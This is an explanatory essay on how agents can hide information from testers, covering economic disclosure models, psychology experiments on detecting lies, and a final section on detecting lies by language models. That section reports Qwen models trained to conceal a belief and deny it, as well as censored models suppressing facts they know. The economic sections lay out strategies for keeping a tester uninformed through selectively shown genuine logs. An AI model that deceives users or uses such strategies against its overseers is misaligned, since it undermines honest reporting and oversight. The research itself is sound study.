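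Getting an agent to reveal its productivity is even harder when productivity can take any value in a range. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) consider a firm that does one project in each of two periods. The project's cost is β, a number only the firm knows, minus the manager's effort. The regulator sees the cost but not β or the effort. It reimburses the cost and pays the manager an additional amount.

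Suppose effort *e* is as unpleasant to the manager as losing *e*²/2 in money. A regulator that knew β would ask for an effort of 1, since up to that point extra effort saves more money than it takes to compensate the manager for it. It would pay him 0.5, just enough to make up for the effort. Now suppose β is 9.9 but the firm has convinced the regulator that it is 10. In the second period the regulator expects a cost of 9, which the manager can reach with an effort of 0.9. That effort is as unpleasant to him as losing 0.405, and he receives 0.5, so he gains 0.095.

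To overstate β by 0.1, the manager has to let the firm's first-period cost rise by 0.1. If the first contract pays him every unit of cost he saves, he would normally choose an effort of 1, and choosing 0.9 loses him only 0.005. He therefore hides the firm's efficiency unless his weight on the second period is below about 0.05. If he overstates β by only 0.01, the weight has to be below about 0.005 to deter him. When β can take any value in a range, he can always imitate a slightly less efficient firm, so he hides the firm's efficiency at any positive weight.

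The regulator cannot solve the problem by paying more for low costs in the first period. A less efficient firm could work hard for one period, collect the payment and quit before the regulator made its demands. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme leads every type of firm to reveal itself.

A binding policy would solve the problem. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator able to bind itself should offer the same scheme in both periods, the one it would choose if there were only one period. But by the second period, the regulator knows exactly how efficient the firm is and has to act as if it did not. An efficient firm keeps a profit that the regulator knows is unnecessary, and a less efficient firm makes less effort than the regulator would now ask of it.

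The example of the capable agent from the start of this section shows roughly when a binding policy is worthwhile for the tester. Suppose an early report of ability is worth 4 to the tester, and the stricter standard is worth another 3. Without a binding policy, the tester gets 7 from each capable agent that reports its ability and nothing from each one that hides it. With a binding policy, it gets 4 from every capable agent. The tester should therefore bind itself only if fewer than 4/7 of capable agents would report their ability without the policy.

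The tester needs a binding policy here, unlike in Sher's problem, but often cannot commit to one. Laffont and Tirole give the examples of governments, which cannot bind their successors, and employers, who cannot describe next year's tasks in this year's contract. Competition can partly substitute for commitment. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which ratchet effects were substantial without competition in the labour market and nearly disappeared with it, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. This is probably because a worker who has shown her ability can move to another employer if the first one raises its demands.

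### Disclosures that set a precedent

An early report can also change how the tester interprets later silence. Einhorn and Ziv (2008), in *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, study firms that may have information in a given year and are more likely to have it if they had it the year before. A firm that discloses something shows that it had information, so if it says nothing a year later, investors suspect that it is hiding bad news. The firm foresees this and may stay silent from the start.

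Extending the earlier seller example to two years shows the size of the effect. Quality is again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, but each seller's quality is drawn afresh each year. Half of the sellers keep records and can always prove their quality, while the rest never can. With only one year, a seller with records would show any result above 41. With two equally important years, a seller that shows its records in the first year must also show them in the second, because buyers would take its silence for the worst possible result. A seller that stays silent in the first year can still hide a poor result in the second. This option is worth about 10 on average, so sellers with records show only first-year results above 52.

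Einhorn and Ziv expect the effect to be stronger for firms with a long history of silence and good past results, and for firms whose managers look far ahead. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed more than 400 executives, who described the same concern and reported trying to avoid precedents that would be hard to maintain.

An agent may also want its early reports to set a precedent. In Bird's *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs* (2018), disclosure costs money, and only the firm knows how much. Investors prefer firms that can disclose cheaply. A firm can signal that its costs are low by disclosing even a low profit. Investors then expect it to keep disclosing, which makes the signal more convincing because meeting that expectation would be expensive for a high-cost firm. Looking ahead therefore makes low-cost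 firms disclose more and high-cost firms disclose less.

### Two genuine logs, one shown

In these examples the agent can protect itself by saying nothing. A tester can try to prevent this by demanding a genuine piece of evidence in every round and waiting until it has enough. This can fail completely if the agent has even a little choice about which evidence to show (Bird and Frug, 2026, *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*).

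Suppose an agent sells a product that is either good or bad. Each month it runs two independent tests on the product and must send the tester one of the two logs, unaltered. A good product passes each test with probability θ_G and a bad one with the lower probability θ_B. If the tester saw every log, or a random selection of them, the share of passes would settle at θ_G or θ_B and reveal whether the product is good.

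The agent has a choice only when one test passed and the other failed. If it shows the failure whenever it has one, the tester sees a pass only when both tests passed, which has probability θ². If it shows the pass whenever it has one, the tester sees a pass unless both tests failed, with probability 1 − (1 − θ)², or 2θ − θ². The agent can produce any frequency of passes between these two by sometimes showing the pass and sometimes the failure.

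An agent with a good product must therefore show passes at least θ_G² of the time, and an agent with a bad one can show them at most 2θ_B − θ_B² of the time. The two can produce the same frequency if

θ_G² ≤ 2θ_B − θ_B².

Bird and Frug call this condition *Keeping in the Dark*. In the symmetric case, each test is as likely to give the right result when the product is good as when it is bad. This probability is the test's accuracy.

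| Accuracy of each test | Share of passes an agent with a good product can show | Share of passes an agent with a bad product can show | Can the shares be equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.36 | no |
| 3/5 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.16 to 0.64 | yes, anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64 |

With an accuracy of 4/5, the tester learns the truth whatever the agent does. If it counted the logs and went by the majority, it would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time after 101 months, even if the agent did everything it could to mislead it.

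With an accuracy of 3/5, both kinds of agent can show passes exactly half of the time. An agent with a good product does this by showing the pass in 29 percent of the months when its results differ, and an agent with a bad product does it by showing the pass in 71 percent of them. The tester then learns nothing about the product from the logs, however many it collects, even though they are all genuine.

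The threshold is an accuracy of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and it rises if the agent can choose from more tests. With *n* tests a month and one log to show, the agent can hide the truth whenever the accuracy is at most (1/2)^(1/*n*). For four tests this is 0.84, so an accuracy of 4/5 is no longer enough to stop the agent from hiding the truth.

### Passes until approval, then noise

Bird and Frug show when an agent with a good product might hide its passes, even though it seems to have no reason to. In their model, the agent knows whether its product is good and wants approval in as many months as possible. Each month, the tester approves the product if the probability that it is good has reached some threshold.

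Suppose each test has an accuracy of 3/5, the initial probability that the product is good is 40 percent, and the threshold is 50 percent. At first the agent shows a pass whenever at least one of its two tests produces one. This happens with probability 0.84 if the product is good and 0.64 if it is bad. The tester knows the agent does this, so each pass multiplies the odds that the product is good by only 0.84/0.64, or 1.31. A reported failure means that both tests failed, so it multiplies the odds by 0.16/0.36, or 0.44.

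If the first two logs are passes, the probability rises from 40 to 47 and then to 53 percent, and the tester approves. From then on, both kinds of agent show passes half the time, so the probability stays at 53 percent and the tester approves the product every month. If the first log is a failure, the probability drops to 23 percent and the agent needs five passes in a row to gain approval.

This plan is an equilibrium. Before approval, a pass always raises the tester's estimate and brings approval closer, so an agent that has a pass wants to show it. After approval, the tester expects both kinds of agent to show passes equally often, so it ignores what it sees. No log can then help or hurt the agent, and it has no reason to depart from the plan.

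An agent with a good product always gets permanent approval eventually. An agent with a bad product gets it about 58 percent of the time, although the tester would eventually have discovered that the product was bad if the agent had kept showing passes whenever it could. Suppose the tester gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 1 from approving a bad one, which matches an approval threshold of 50 percent. In the long run, the tester gains an average of about 0.05 a month, compared with 0.40 if it learned whether the product was good.

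All the information therefore comes from the early logs, however long the record that follows. A tester that looked only at the number of logs would mistakenly trust an agent more the longer its record.

The theory also allows another equilibrium, in which agents always show every pass they can and the tester learns the truth. But even an agent with a good product would prefer to stop informing the tester once it has approval, because a run of bad luck could otherwise make it lose approval for some months. This plan is demanding, since agents have to mix passes and failures in the right proportions even though they no longer care which log they show. If the tester noticed that agents with good products were showing more passes than the others, the logs would become informative again.

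### Wasting no credibility

The tester approves products only if at least half of those it approves are good. If 40 percent of products are good, an agent can therefore get at most 80 percent approved, made up of all the good ones and an equal number of bad ones. In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow derived the general form of this limit for an agent that can design any test and commit to reporting the result. At this limit, the tester gains nothing compared with refusing every product.

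The simple plan gets about 75 percent of products approved. It could do better, because the tester's estimate jumps from 47 to 53 percent when 50 would be enough for approval. Bird and Frug give a finer plan that avoids such jumps. In the first month, an agent with a good product and mixed results shows the pass only 77 percent of the time. A pass then raises the estimate to 43 percent, and one more ordinary pass would raise it to exactly 50.

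An agent in that position would normally want to show the pass every time. To make it indifferent, the plan adds a waiting period after a pass, when all logs are uninformative and the tester refuses approval. The agent cannot shorten the wait, because the tester ignores anything shown during it. By repeating these steps often enough, the agent can bring the approval rate as close to 80 percent as it likes.

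The construction works only if the initial estimate allows a wait before approval. In the example, it fails for estimates between 43 and 50 percent, and Bird and Frug prove that no other equilibrium gets arbitrarily close to the ceiling in that range. The construction also requires the agents and the tester to agree exactly on when each waiting period begins and ends. The simple plan is easier to imagine in practice and already causes most of the damage.

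### An agent that starts out knowing nothing

In these plans, agents with good and bad products behave differently because they know which kind they have. In Bird and Frug's second scenario, the agent initially knows no more than the tester. A politician wants to carry out one of two reforms, Green or Blue, which she and a bureaucrat initially consider equally likely to be right. She acts only when she is 95 percent sure which is right. The bureaucrat dislikes both reforms and wants to keep her from learning. Each month he receives two independent signals, each of which points to the right reform with probability 3/5, and must show her one.

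In the first month, the bureaucrat cannot avoid giving her some information about which colour is right. Let α be the probability that he shows the green signal when he has one of each colour. She sees green with probability 0.36 + 0.48α if Green is right and 0.16 + 0.48α if Blue is right. He doesn't know which is right, so α is the same in both cases and the two probabilities always differ by 0.20. To close that gap, he would have to show green more often when Blue is right, which would require private information.

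He can collect this information from the signals he hides. Suppose he shows one of his two signals at random each month. The signal he hides is independent of the one he shows, so after seven months he has seven signals that the politician hasn't seen. From then on, whenever he has one signal of each colour, he shows the one that doesn't match the majority colour among the seven.

With seven hidden signals, the majority is right with probability 0.710. In months with mixed signals, he therefore shows green with probability 0.710 if Blue is right and 0.290 if Green is right, a difference of 0.420. Mixed signals occur with probability 0.48, so he needs a difference of at least 0.20/0.48, or 0.417, to offset the gap. Seven signals are just enough, since with five the majority is right with probability 0.683 and the difference is only 0.365. A sixth does not help because it can only produce ties.

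The bureaucrat slightly overshoots with this rule, but he can correct this by occasionally choosing at random. The politician then learns nothing from his reports, and the bureaucrat can continue this forever. Bird and Frug prove that the method works whatever the politician believed at the start. It would also work if she had private information of her own.

In the first seven months she has seen seven random signals, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. Even if all seven agree, she is only 94.5 percent sure. An eighth that agreed could have taken her to 96 percent and triggered a reform. She is usually far less certain, and nearly half of the time she ends up only 60 percent sure of one of the reforms. With a more elaborate strategy, the bureaucrat can also stop a politician who acts at 92.5 percent.

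The bureaucrat's success depends heavily on how accurate the signals are. The table applies Bird and Frug's condition to other levels of accuracy, again for a bureaucrat who shows signals at random until he can block learning. The last column gives the chance that the politician reaches 95 percent before the bureaucrat can do so.

| Accuracy of each signal | Months until he can block learning | Chance that she has already acted |
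|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 11 | 49% |
| 0.70 | 23 | 96% |
| 0.71 or more | never | she always learns in the end |

An uninformed agent is therefore most dangerous when each signal is weak. When signals are stronger, the politician usually learns the truth from the agent's random reports before the agent has enough private information to hide it, although a cleverer strategy might delay this.

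### Complete learning or almost none

Bird and Frug's general theorem covers any finite number of states and any fixed rule about what the agent may report after seeing its data. The tester eventually learns the state if none of the report frequencies that the agent could produce in one state are possible in another. This holds even if the agent knows the state and keeps changing its behaviour in response to what has happened.

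If the states have more than one frequency in common, an agent that knows the state can lead the tester to almost any pattern of beliefs. The theorem allows any pattern with a finite number of different beliefs, provided they average out to what the tester believed at the start, as Bayes' rule requires.

The proof has agents decide at the start what percentage of passes to show. In the example with 40 percent good products and an accuracy of 3/5, both kinds of agent can show 50 or 60 percent passes. Suppose agents with good products always show 50 percent. Each agent with a bad product chooses at random once, at the start, showing 50 percent with probability 2/3 and 60 percent otherwise. In the long run, the tester finds that half of the products with 50 percent passes are good and that all of those with 60 percent are bad. It approves the products with 50 percent passes, which make up 80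 percent of all products, and this is the ceiling. More passes indicate a bad product here because the meaning of a frequency depends entirely on which agents produce it.

This shows what agents could do, but not whether they would want to. An agent with a bad product gains nothing by showing 60 percent passes, so it would ignore the draw. The plan with waiting periods is much more complicated because it has to give every agent a reason to follow it.

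When there are more than two states, the agent may be able to make some of them look alike to the tester but not others. Suppose a product can be poor, middling or excellent and passes each test with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. An agent with a poor product can show at most 36 percent passes and one with an excellent product at least 64 percent, so the tester can always tell these apart. An agent with a middling product can show anything from 25 to 75 percent and can imitate either. If 80 percent of products are middling and 10 percent each are poor and excellent, half of the agents with middling products can join those with poor products in showing 30 percent passes, and the other half can join those with excellent products in showing 70 percent. The tester then never becomes more than 20 percent sure that a product is poor or excellent.

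The theorem also applies to agents that summarise data. In another of Bird and Frug's examples, an analyst takes three measurements, each of which is −2, 0 or 2. He may remove one as unrepresentative and must report the average of the other two. Suppose the true effect is positive, so that 2 comes up with probability 4/9, 0 with probability 3/9 and −2 with probability 2/9. By removing mostly high values, in carefully chosen proportions, the analyst can make his reports perfectly symmetric around zero:

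| Reported average | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports | 8.8% | 23.0% | 36.4% | 23.0% | 8.8% |

If the effect is negative, he can produce the same reports by removing mostly low values. A reader of his reports would never learn the sign of the effect, even though positive measurements are twice as common as negative ones when the effect is positive and half as common when it is negative.

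The analyst cannot always do this. When the probabilities of 2 and −2 differ by about 0.28, he can still bring the average report to zero in both cases by always removing the highest or the lowest value. But the reports are then distributed differently in the two cases, so a tester that checks the whole distribution can tell the cases apart, although one that keeps only a running average cannot.

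### Letting the tester pick the log

The agent's power comes from choosing a log after it has seen both. The tester can remove this choice without reading any more logs. Each month the agent commits to both logs, and the tester tosses a coin to decide which one the agent must open.

If both tests passed, the tester always sees a pass, and if the results differ, it sees one half of the time. The probability of a pass is therefore

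θ² + ½ × 2θ(1 − θ) = θ.

The frequencies return to θ_G and θ_B. The two ranges in the earlier table shrink to single points (0.6 and 0.4 for an accuracy of 3/5), so the agent has nothing left to plan. A tester that starts out 50 percent sure needs about 37 months on average to become 95 percent sure, but under the plans above it might never become that sure.

As with any challenge, the agent must not be able to foresee the result, but the coin need not be perfectly fair. Suppose the tester opens the first log with probability *q*, which is at least 1/2. By choosing which result to put first, an agent with mixed results can then show a pass with a probability of up to *q* or as low as 1 − *q*. With an accuracy of 3/5, the two kinds of agent can produce the same frequency if

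0.36 + 0.48(1 − *q*) ≤ 0.16 + 0.48*q*,

which requires *q* to be at least 0.71. A somewhat biased coin therefore slows the tester down but still lets it learn.

The problem comes from agents being able to change how they select logs, not from selection alone. If agents with an accuracy of 3/5 always showed a pass when they had one, the tester would learn slightly faster than from logs picked at random, because a failure would prove that both tests had failed. Opening logs at random protects the tester because it no longer has to guess how agents select them.

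The remedy works only if the logs are authentic and complete, so the tester has to know that the agent ran exactly two tests. Suppose the agent secretly ran four tests a month, each with an accuracy of 3/5, and committed to whichever two logs it preferred. An agent with a bad product could then show a pass rate as high as 70 percent, and one with a good product a rate as low as 30 percent. The two ranges would overlap again, even though every log was genuine and the tester chose at random.

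Forged logs have the same effect. Bird and Frug's framework includes agents that can sometimes replace a result with one they have made up. If an agent can do this to a share *f* of its logs before it commits to them, an agent with a good product must show a pass rate of at least (1 − *f*)θ_G, and one with a bad product can show a pass rate as high as (1 − *f*)θ_B + *f*. The agents can hide the truth completely once they can forge one log in six at an accuracy of 3/5, or three in eight at an accuracy of 4/5.

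## Experiments on repeated and unexpected questions

The agents in the previous sections work out the best report for every round, but most people cannot do that when they lie. They may forget a detail they invented or face a question they did not anticipate. Psychologists have tested whether these difficulties distinguish liars from honest people, mostly by asking volunteers to lie or tell the truth about an event the researchers staged.

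### The same story told twice

In 1999, the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed the *repeat versus reconstruct* hypothesis. It holds that a liar prepares a story and tries to repeat it in each interview, while a truth-teller reconstructs the event from memory each time, so some details disappear between interviews and others appear for the first time. If this is right, an honest account may change at least as much as a false one, although police officers and laypeople often take a changing story as a sign of lying.

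Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson tested the hypothesis on ten pairs of people with a true alibi and ten pairs who had made one up. Interviewers questioned each person twice. Liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent from one interview to the next, and truth-tellers were more likely to add details they had left out before. Partners who lied also agreed with each other more than partners who told the truth.

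Finding equal consistency in one small experiment is only weak evidence that liars and truth-tellers are equally consistent. With 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers, a difference would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* avoids this problem by combining 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It reports each difference as *g*, the difference in average inconsistency between liars and truth-tellers, in standard deviations.

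| What the tester compares | *g* | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| One person's statements at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by people who tell the same story | 0.39 | 58% |
| A statement and the tester's evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

The last column converts *g* into a success rate, assuming that half of the people lie, that scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, and that the tester uses the best cut-off. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

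Consistency across interviews therefore barely distinguishes liars from truth-tellers. The data are almost ten times as likely if the two are equally consistent as if they differ. Inconsistency within a single statement distinguishes them slightly better, but the effect is fragile and comes mainly from outright contradictions, which are rare. The result for groups is inconclusive, since the data fit a moderate difference about as well as no difference.

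People who judge these statements still rely on consistency. Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson had 120 undergraduates judge suspects who had been interviewed repeatedly. The students' accuracy was modest, and those who received more statements did no better. The students most often justified their verdicts by whether the two suspects in a pair agreed. If lying pairs agree more than honest ones, as in the alibi experiment, treating agreement as a sign of honesty favors the liars.

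Results for pairs also depend on what researchers count as inconsistent. Two witnesses can mention almost entirely different details without contradicting each other. *Come lie with me*, a thesis on groups of liars, finds that readers trusted statements less when they contradicted each other, but not when they merely had little in common. It also finds that the difference between honest and lying pairs depends on how noticeable the details were. For example, two honest people may both remember a fire alarm but not the colour of the carpet.

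### Questions the liars had not rehearsed

If liars are consistent because they have prepared, a tester can ask about something they did not prepare for. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed the members of pairs who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had done so and others were lying. The interviewer began with questions that the liars could expect, then asked about the layout of the room and the order of events, and had each person draw the restaurant.

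Lying pairs agreed less than honest pairs, but only on the unexpected questions. According to the abstract, reprinted in *What's a good trick for outsmarting liars?* (2011), agreement on these questions correctly classified up to 80 percent of liars and truth-tellers, and the drawings worked best. That is the best result among several measures, and such figures usually fall in repeat tests. Still, the experiment helps explain why Granhag and colleagues found the opposite, since separated liars have to guess only about details they did not agree on beforehand.

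When a liar is questioned alone, there is no partner's account to compare, so researchers have looked at other signs, such as how much detail the answers contain. In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers*, Lancaster, Vrij and colleagues had 40 people carry out five tasks in a room. Another 40 watched the room through a window and made up a story about doing five tasks there. The interviewer asked pairs of questions, each pair on one theme. The first question was easy to foresee, and the second asked for a description of the events from a different position or in a different order. Both groups found the second kind harder, but the liars' answers lost more detail. Unlike the truth-tellers, who could still search their memories, the liars had to make up these answers on the spot.

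This difference does not always appear. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars planned to install a virus on a network computer, and truth-tellers planned to install a harmless presentation program. Someone stopped them beforehand and asked about their plans. Unexpected questions drew longer answers than expected ones, but neither human coders nor software found any difference between liars and truth-tellers in how plausible or detailed their answers were.

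Liars can also prepare once they know what kind of question is coming. In an experiment reported in *Inconsistencies as cues to deception*, some liars learned before committing a mock crime that the interview would include a spatial task, such as drawing on a restaurant's floor plan. They gave more spatial detail than the truth-tellers, so an interviewer who took detail as a sign of honesty would have believed the liars. Liars who were not warned were no less consistent than truth-tellers, so surprising them did not expose them either.

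Observers may fail to use real differences in how liars and truth-tellers react. In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked children questions they could not have foreseen. The children's willingness to answer helped distinguish liars from truth-tellers, but people who watched these interviews detected lies no better than people who watched children answer expected questions.

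*A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a meta-analysis by Vrij, Fisher and Blank, includes 14 studies that directly compared a standard interview with one designed to make lying harder. The second kind did better, correctly identifying 67 percent of liars and 67 percent of truth-tellers. But it combines unexpected questions with giving interviewees an extra mental task and encouraging them to say more, so the average doesn't show how much the unexpected questions contribute.

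A success rate of 67 percent is also less useful outside the laboratory, where liars may be rare. If 5 percent of people lie, as in the earlier example of changed accounts, a tester with this accuracy would wrongly suspect about nine honest people for every liar caught.

### An account first, the evidence later

The largest difference in the table above appears when the tester has evidence the agent is unaware of. Suppose a camera recorded a suspect entering a shop shortly before a theft. If the interviewer shows her the recording first, a guilty suspect can say she went in to buy milk, just as an innocent one might. If the interviewer first asks what she did that afternoon, a guilty suspect may say she was never near the shop, while an innocent one has less reason to leave out the visit.

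Psychologists call this approach the *strategic use of evidence*. Maria Hartwig and colleagues published an early study of it in 2006, and later experiments have varied the timing. In a typical design, some participants steal an object, others do something innocent in the same place, and all deny the theft. The interviewer presents the evidence before asking for an account, after hearing it, or in steps. In a stepwise interview, the suspect might first hear that somebody saw her in the area, and only later that a camera recorded her at the shop door. She can change her story after each step, but the earlier versions are on record.

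*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz, 2021) updated a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and colleagues. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and they did so more often when the interviewer revealed it late or gradually. However, smaller studies tended to report larger differences (a small-study effect). This can happen when small experiments that find no difference go unpublished, in which case the true benefit of waiting is smaller than the review's average.

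In a more recent experiment, *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength* (2024), participants had to convince an interviewer that they were innocent. Late disclosure again produced more contradictions with the evidence, and also more contradictions within the statements. It did not damage the rapport between interviewer and suspect or produce more new information for the investigation. The researchers also tried to vary the strength of the evidence, with no clear effect. Participants did not consistently perceive the supposedly stronger evidence as stronger, so we can conclude little from the experiment about whether strength matters.

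The *g* of 1.38 for contradictions with evidence is several times as large as any of the others, and the effect was strongest when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually. But the method requires correct evidence that the suspect does not know about, and a question that gives an honest person a fair chance to remember. An innocent suspect who forgot a two-minute stop at a shop can contradict the recording just as a thief would. The interviewer can reduce this risk by asking her directly, before showing her the recording, whether she went near the shop. She may then remember the stop and correct her account. If she repeats her denial, she either still does not remember or is lying.

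### Volunteers who lie because they were asked to

Researchers know who lied in these experiments because they decide who will lie, but this also makes the lies unlike those of real suspects. Many participants are students, and none face prison if their lies fail. They usually tell a single lie about an event from the same day, with little time to prepare. A real suspect may have weeks to prepare, and may have chosen to lie because she is good at it.

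It is unclear which way this biases the results. Fear of prison could make a guilty suspect more nervous and more likely to slip, but it could also make her prepare more carefully. The results for forewarned liars suggest that preparation matters a great deal. If interviewers always asked for a drawing of the room, liars would soon learn to agree beforehand on where the tables were. They could also learn to admit harmless facts that a camera might have recorded. A technique that depends on surprise may therefore become less effective as more interviewers use it.

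The people who developed these techniques have also done much of the testing. Vrij took part in both the restaurant experiment and the meta-analysis of the cognitive approach. Granhag and Hartwig co-wrote *Scientific Interrogation* (Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues, 2025), an account of the strategic use of evidence. Their involvement does not make the results wrong, and Vrij and Granhag both co-authored the disappointing result with observers of children. But scoring consistency requires judgment, and one coder may treat "around noon" and "half past twelve" as a contradiction while another may not. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* calls for more transparent coding, more realistic experiments, and a distinction between contradictions about central facts and those about minor details.

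### Who should choose what to verify?

Economists avoid the problem of scoring answers by having people play a game with exact rules. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) describes such a game, played by 192 people at the University of Nottingham. The 2023 version adds treatments and reports on 540 people. An agent receives two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and tells the tester what they are, but may lie. The tester should accept a good hand, meaning one that totals at least 11, and refuse any other. The agent earns a point whenever the tester accepts, and the tester earns one whenever it decides correctly.

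In one treatment, the tester decides from the claim alone. In another, the tester picks one card to look at after hearing the claim. In the third, the agent picks the card to show. The Nottingham team repeated all three with a lower threshold of 9. Each person played 30 rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each round, and each point was worth 50 pence.

| | Correct decisions, threshold 11 | Correct decisions, threshold 9 |
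|---|---|---|
| Tester sees only the claim | 52% | 64% |
| Agent chooses the card | 77% | 83% |
| Tester chooses the card | 78% | 87% |
| Best equilibrium with one visible card | 81% | 89% |

Seeing one card helped the tester considerably. Without it, testers did slightly worse than if they had ignored every claim and always refused, which would have been right 56 percent of the time with the threshold at 11. Agents were more honest than they had to be, telling the truth about 12 percent of their bad hands. A tester that made the best use of this could have been right 63 percent of the time.

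Whether the agent or the tester chose the card made no statistically significant difference, although people behaved differently in the two treatments. Agents who could choose between two different cards showed the higher one 96 percent of the time when they claimed a good hand at the threshold of 11. Testers who could choose checked the higher of two different claims only 65 percent of the time, as though they were making random spot checks. They caught more lies than when the agent chose, finding a false number in 30 percent of the claims of a good hand, and they nearly always refused after finding one. But because they often checked the lower card, they saw less of the strongest evidence, finding a card of 7 or more in only 66 percent of the hands that contained one, compared with 97 percent when the agent chose.

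Glazer and Rubinstein's theory predicts the tie. In this game, the tester does best to accept any hand with a card of at least 7. That rule is wrong for 15 of the 81 possible hands: 12 bad hands that contain such a card, such as 9 and 1, and three good hands that don't, such as 6 and 5. The tester can keep errors this low whether it or the agent chooses the card. The experiment therefore does not test problems like the three logs, where an unpredictable request makes errors less likely.

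The tie is also uncertain. Players in the same group influence one another, so Burdea and colleagues compared group averages, with only eight groups per treatment. Their test could therefore miss a modest advantage for testers that choose. With the threshold at 9, those testers were right four percentage points more often.

Agents lied differently when their claims could be checked. With a bad hand and a threshold of 11, they raised the total to exactly 11 in 42 percent of cases when the tester could choose a card to check, compared with 22 percent when no check was possible. An agent with a 9 and a 1, for example, could report the 9 truthfully and claim that the 1 was a 2. The earlier theory predicts this kind of lie, in which the false account stays close to the truth wherever the tester might look.

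### Follow-up questions for language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times and often still can't tell whether a false answer is a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green may now believe it, or may say it by reflex. In either case, there is no hidden belief for a second question to reveal. The same problem arises with a person who sincerely misremembers.

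Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wanted lies they could verify, so they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. One version acted on a hidden belief that the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb. When asked whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information, although it had written in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this. A tester could have noticed that the denial did not fit the translation.

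Cooney and colleagues then tested four methods of detecting the lies. Two add questions after the model's answer but do not rely on its replies. In one, the researchers ask unrelated yes/no questions and examine the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". In the other, which they call Did-You-Lie, they ask a follow-up question and examine patterns in the model's internal calculations. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers recognised; on this measure, guessing scores 0.5.

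When researchers instructed the original models to lie about trivia, the three methods that do not read the written reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. Half of these instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. On the models trained to hide something, Did-You-Lie fell to 0.65 and the other two methods fell to about 0.5. A separate AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but that comparison favours the judge because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify that the models were lying.

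In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied falsehoods that resulted from censorship rather than being created for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about these subjects but sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge and usually suppressed it. The researchers chose 90 questions that tended to produce falsehoods and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model.

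They asked each question ten times, each time in a new conversation, and counted how often the answers stated or contradicted each fact. Unlike a person in a second interview, a model in a new conversation has no earlier answer to repeat, so its answers can disagree in a way that a rehearsed liar's do not. Disagreement alone would not prove a lie, since a model that is only guessing also gives different answers.

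When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answers and asked it to classify them, it detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model did. They also trained the models on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, including some in which the model confessed to deceiving the user earlier in the conversation. This training was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers, though no method eliminated the false ones.

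Neither study measures how often a model repeats, revises or admits a false statement when a user questions it in the same conversation. Cooney and colleagues trained their models to deny what they were hiding and left out one version that did not lie consistently enough, so the denials do not show what an ordinary model would do. The censored models recognised their own false answers when asked to classify them, but a model might still defend such an answer to the user who received it.
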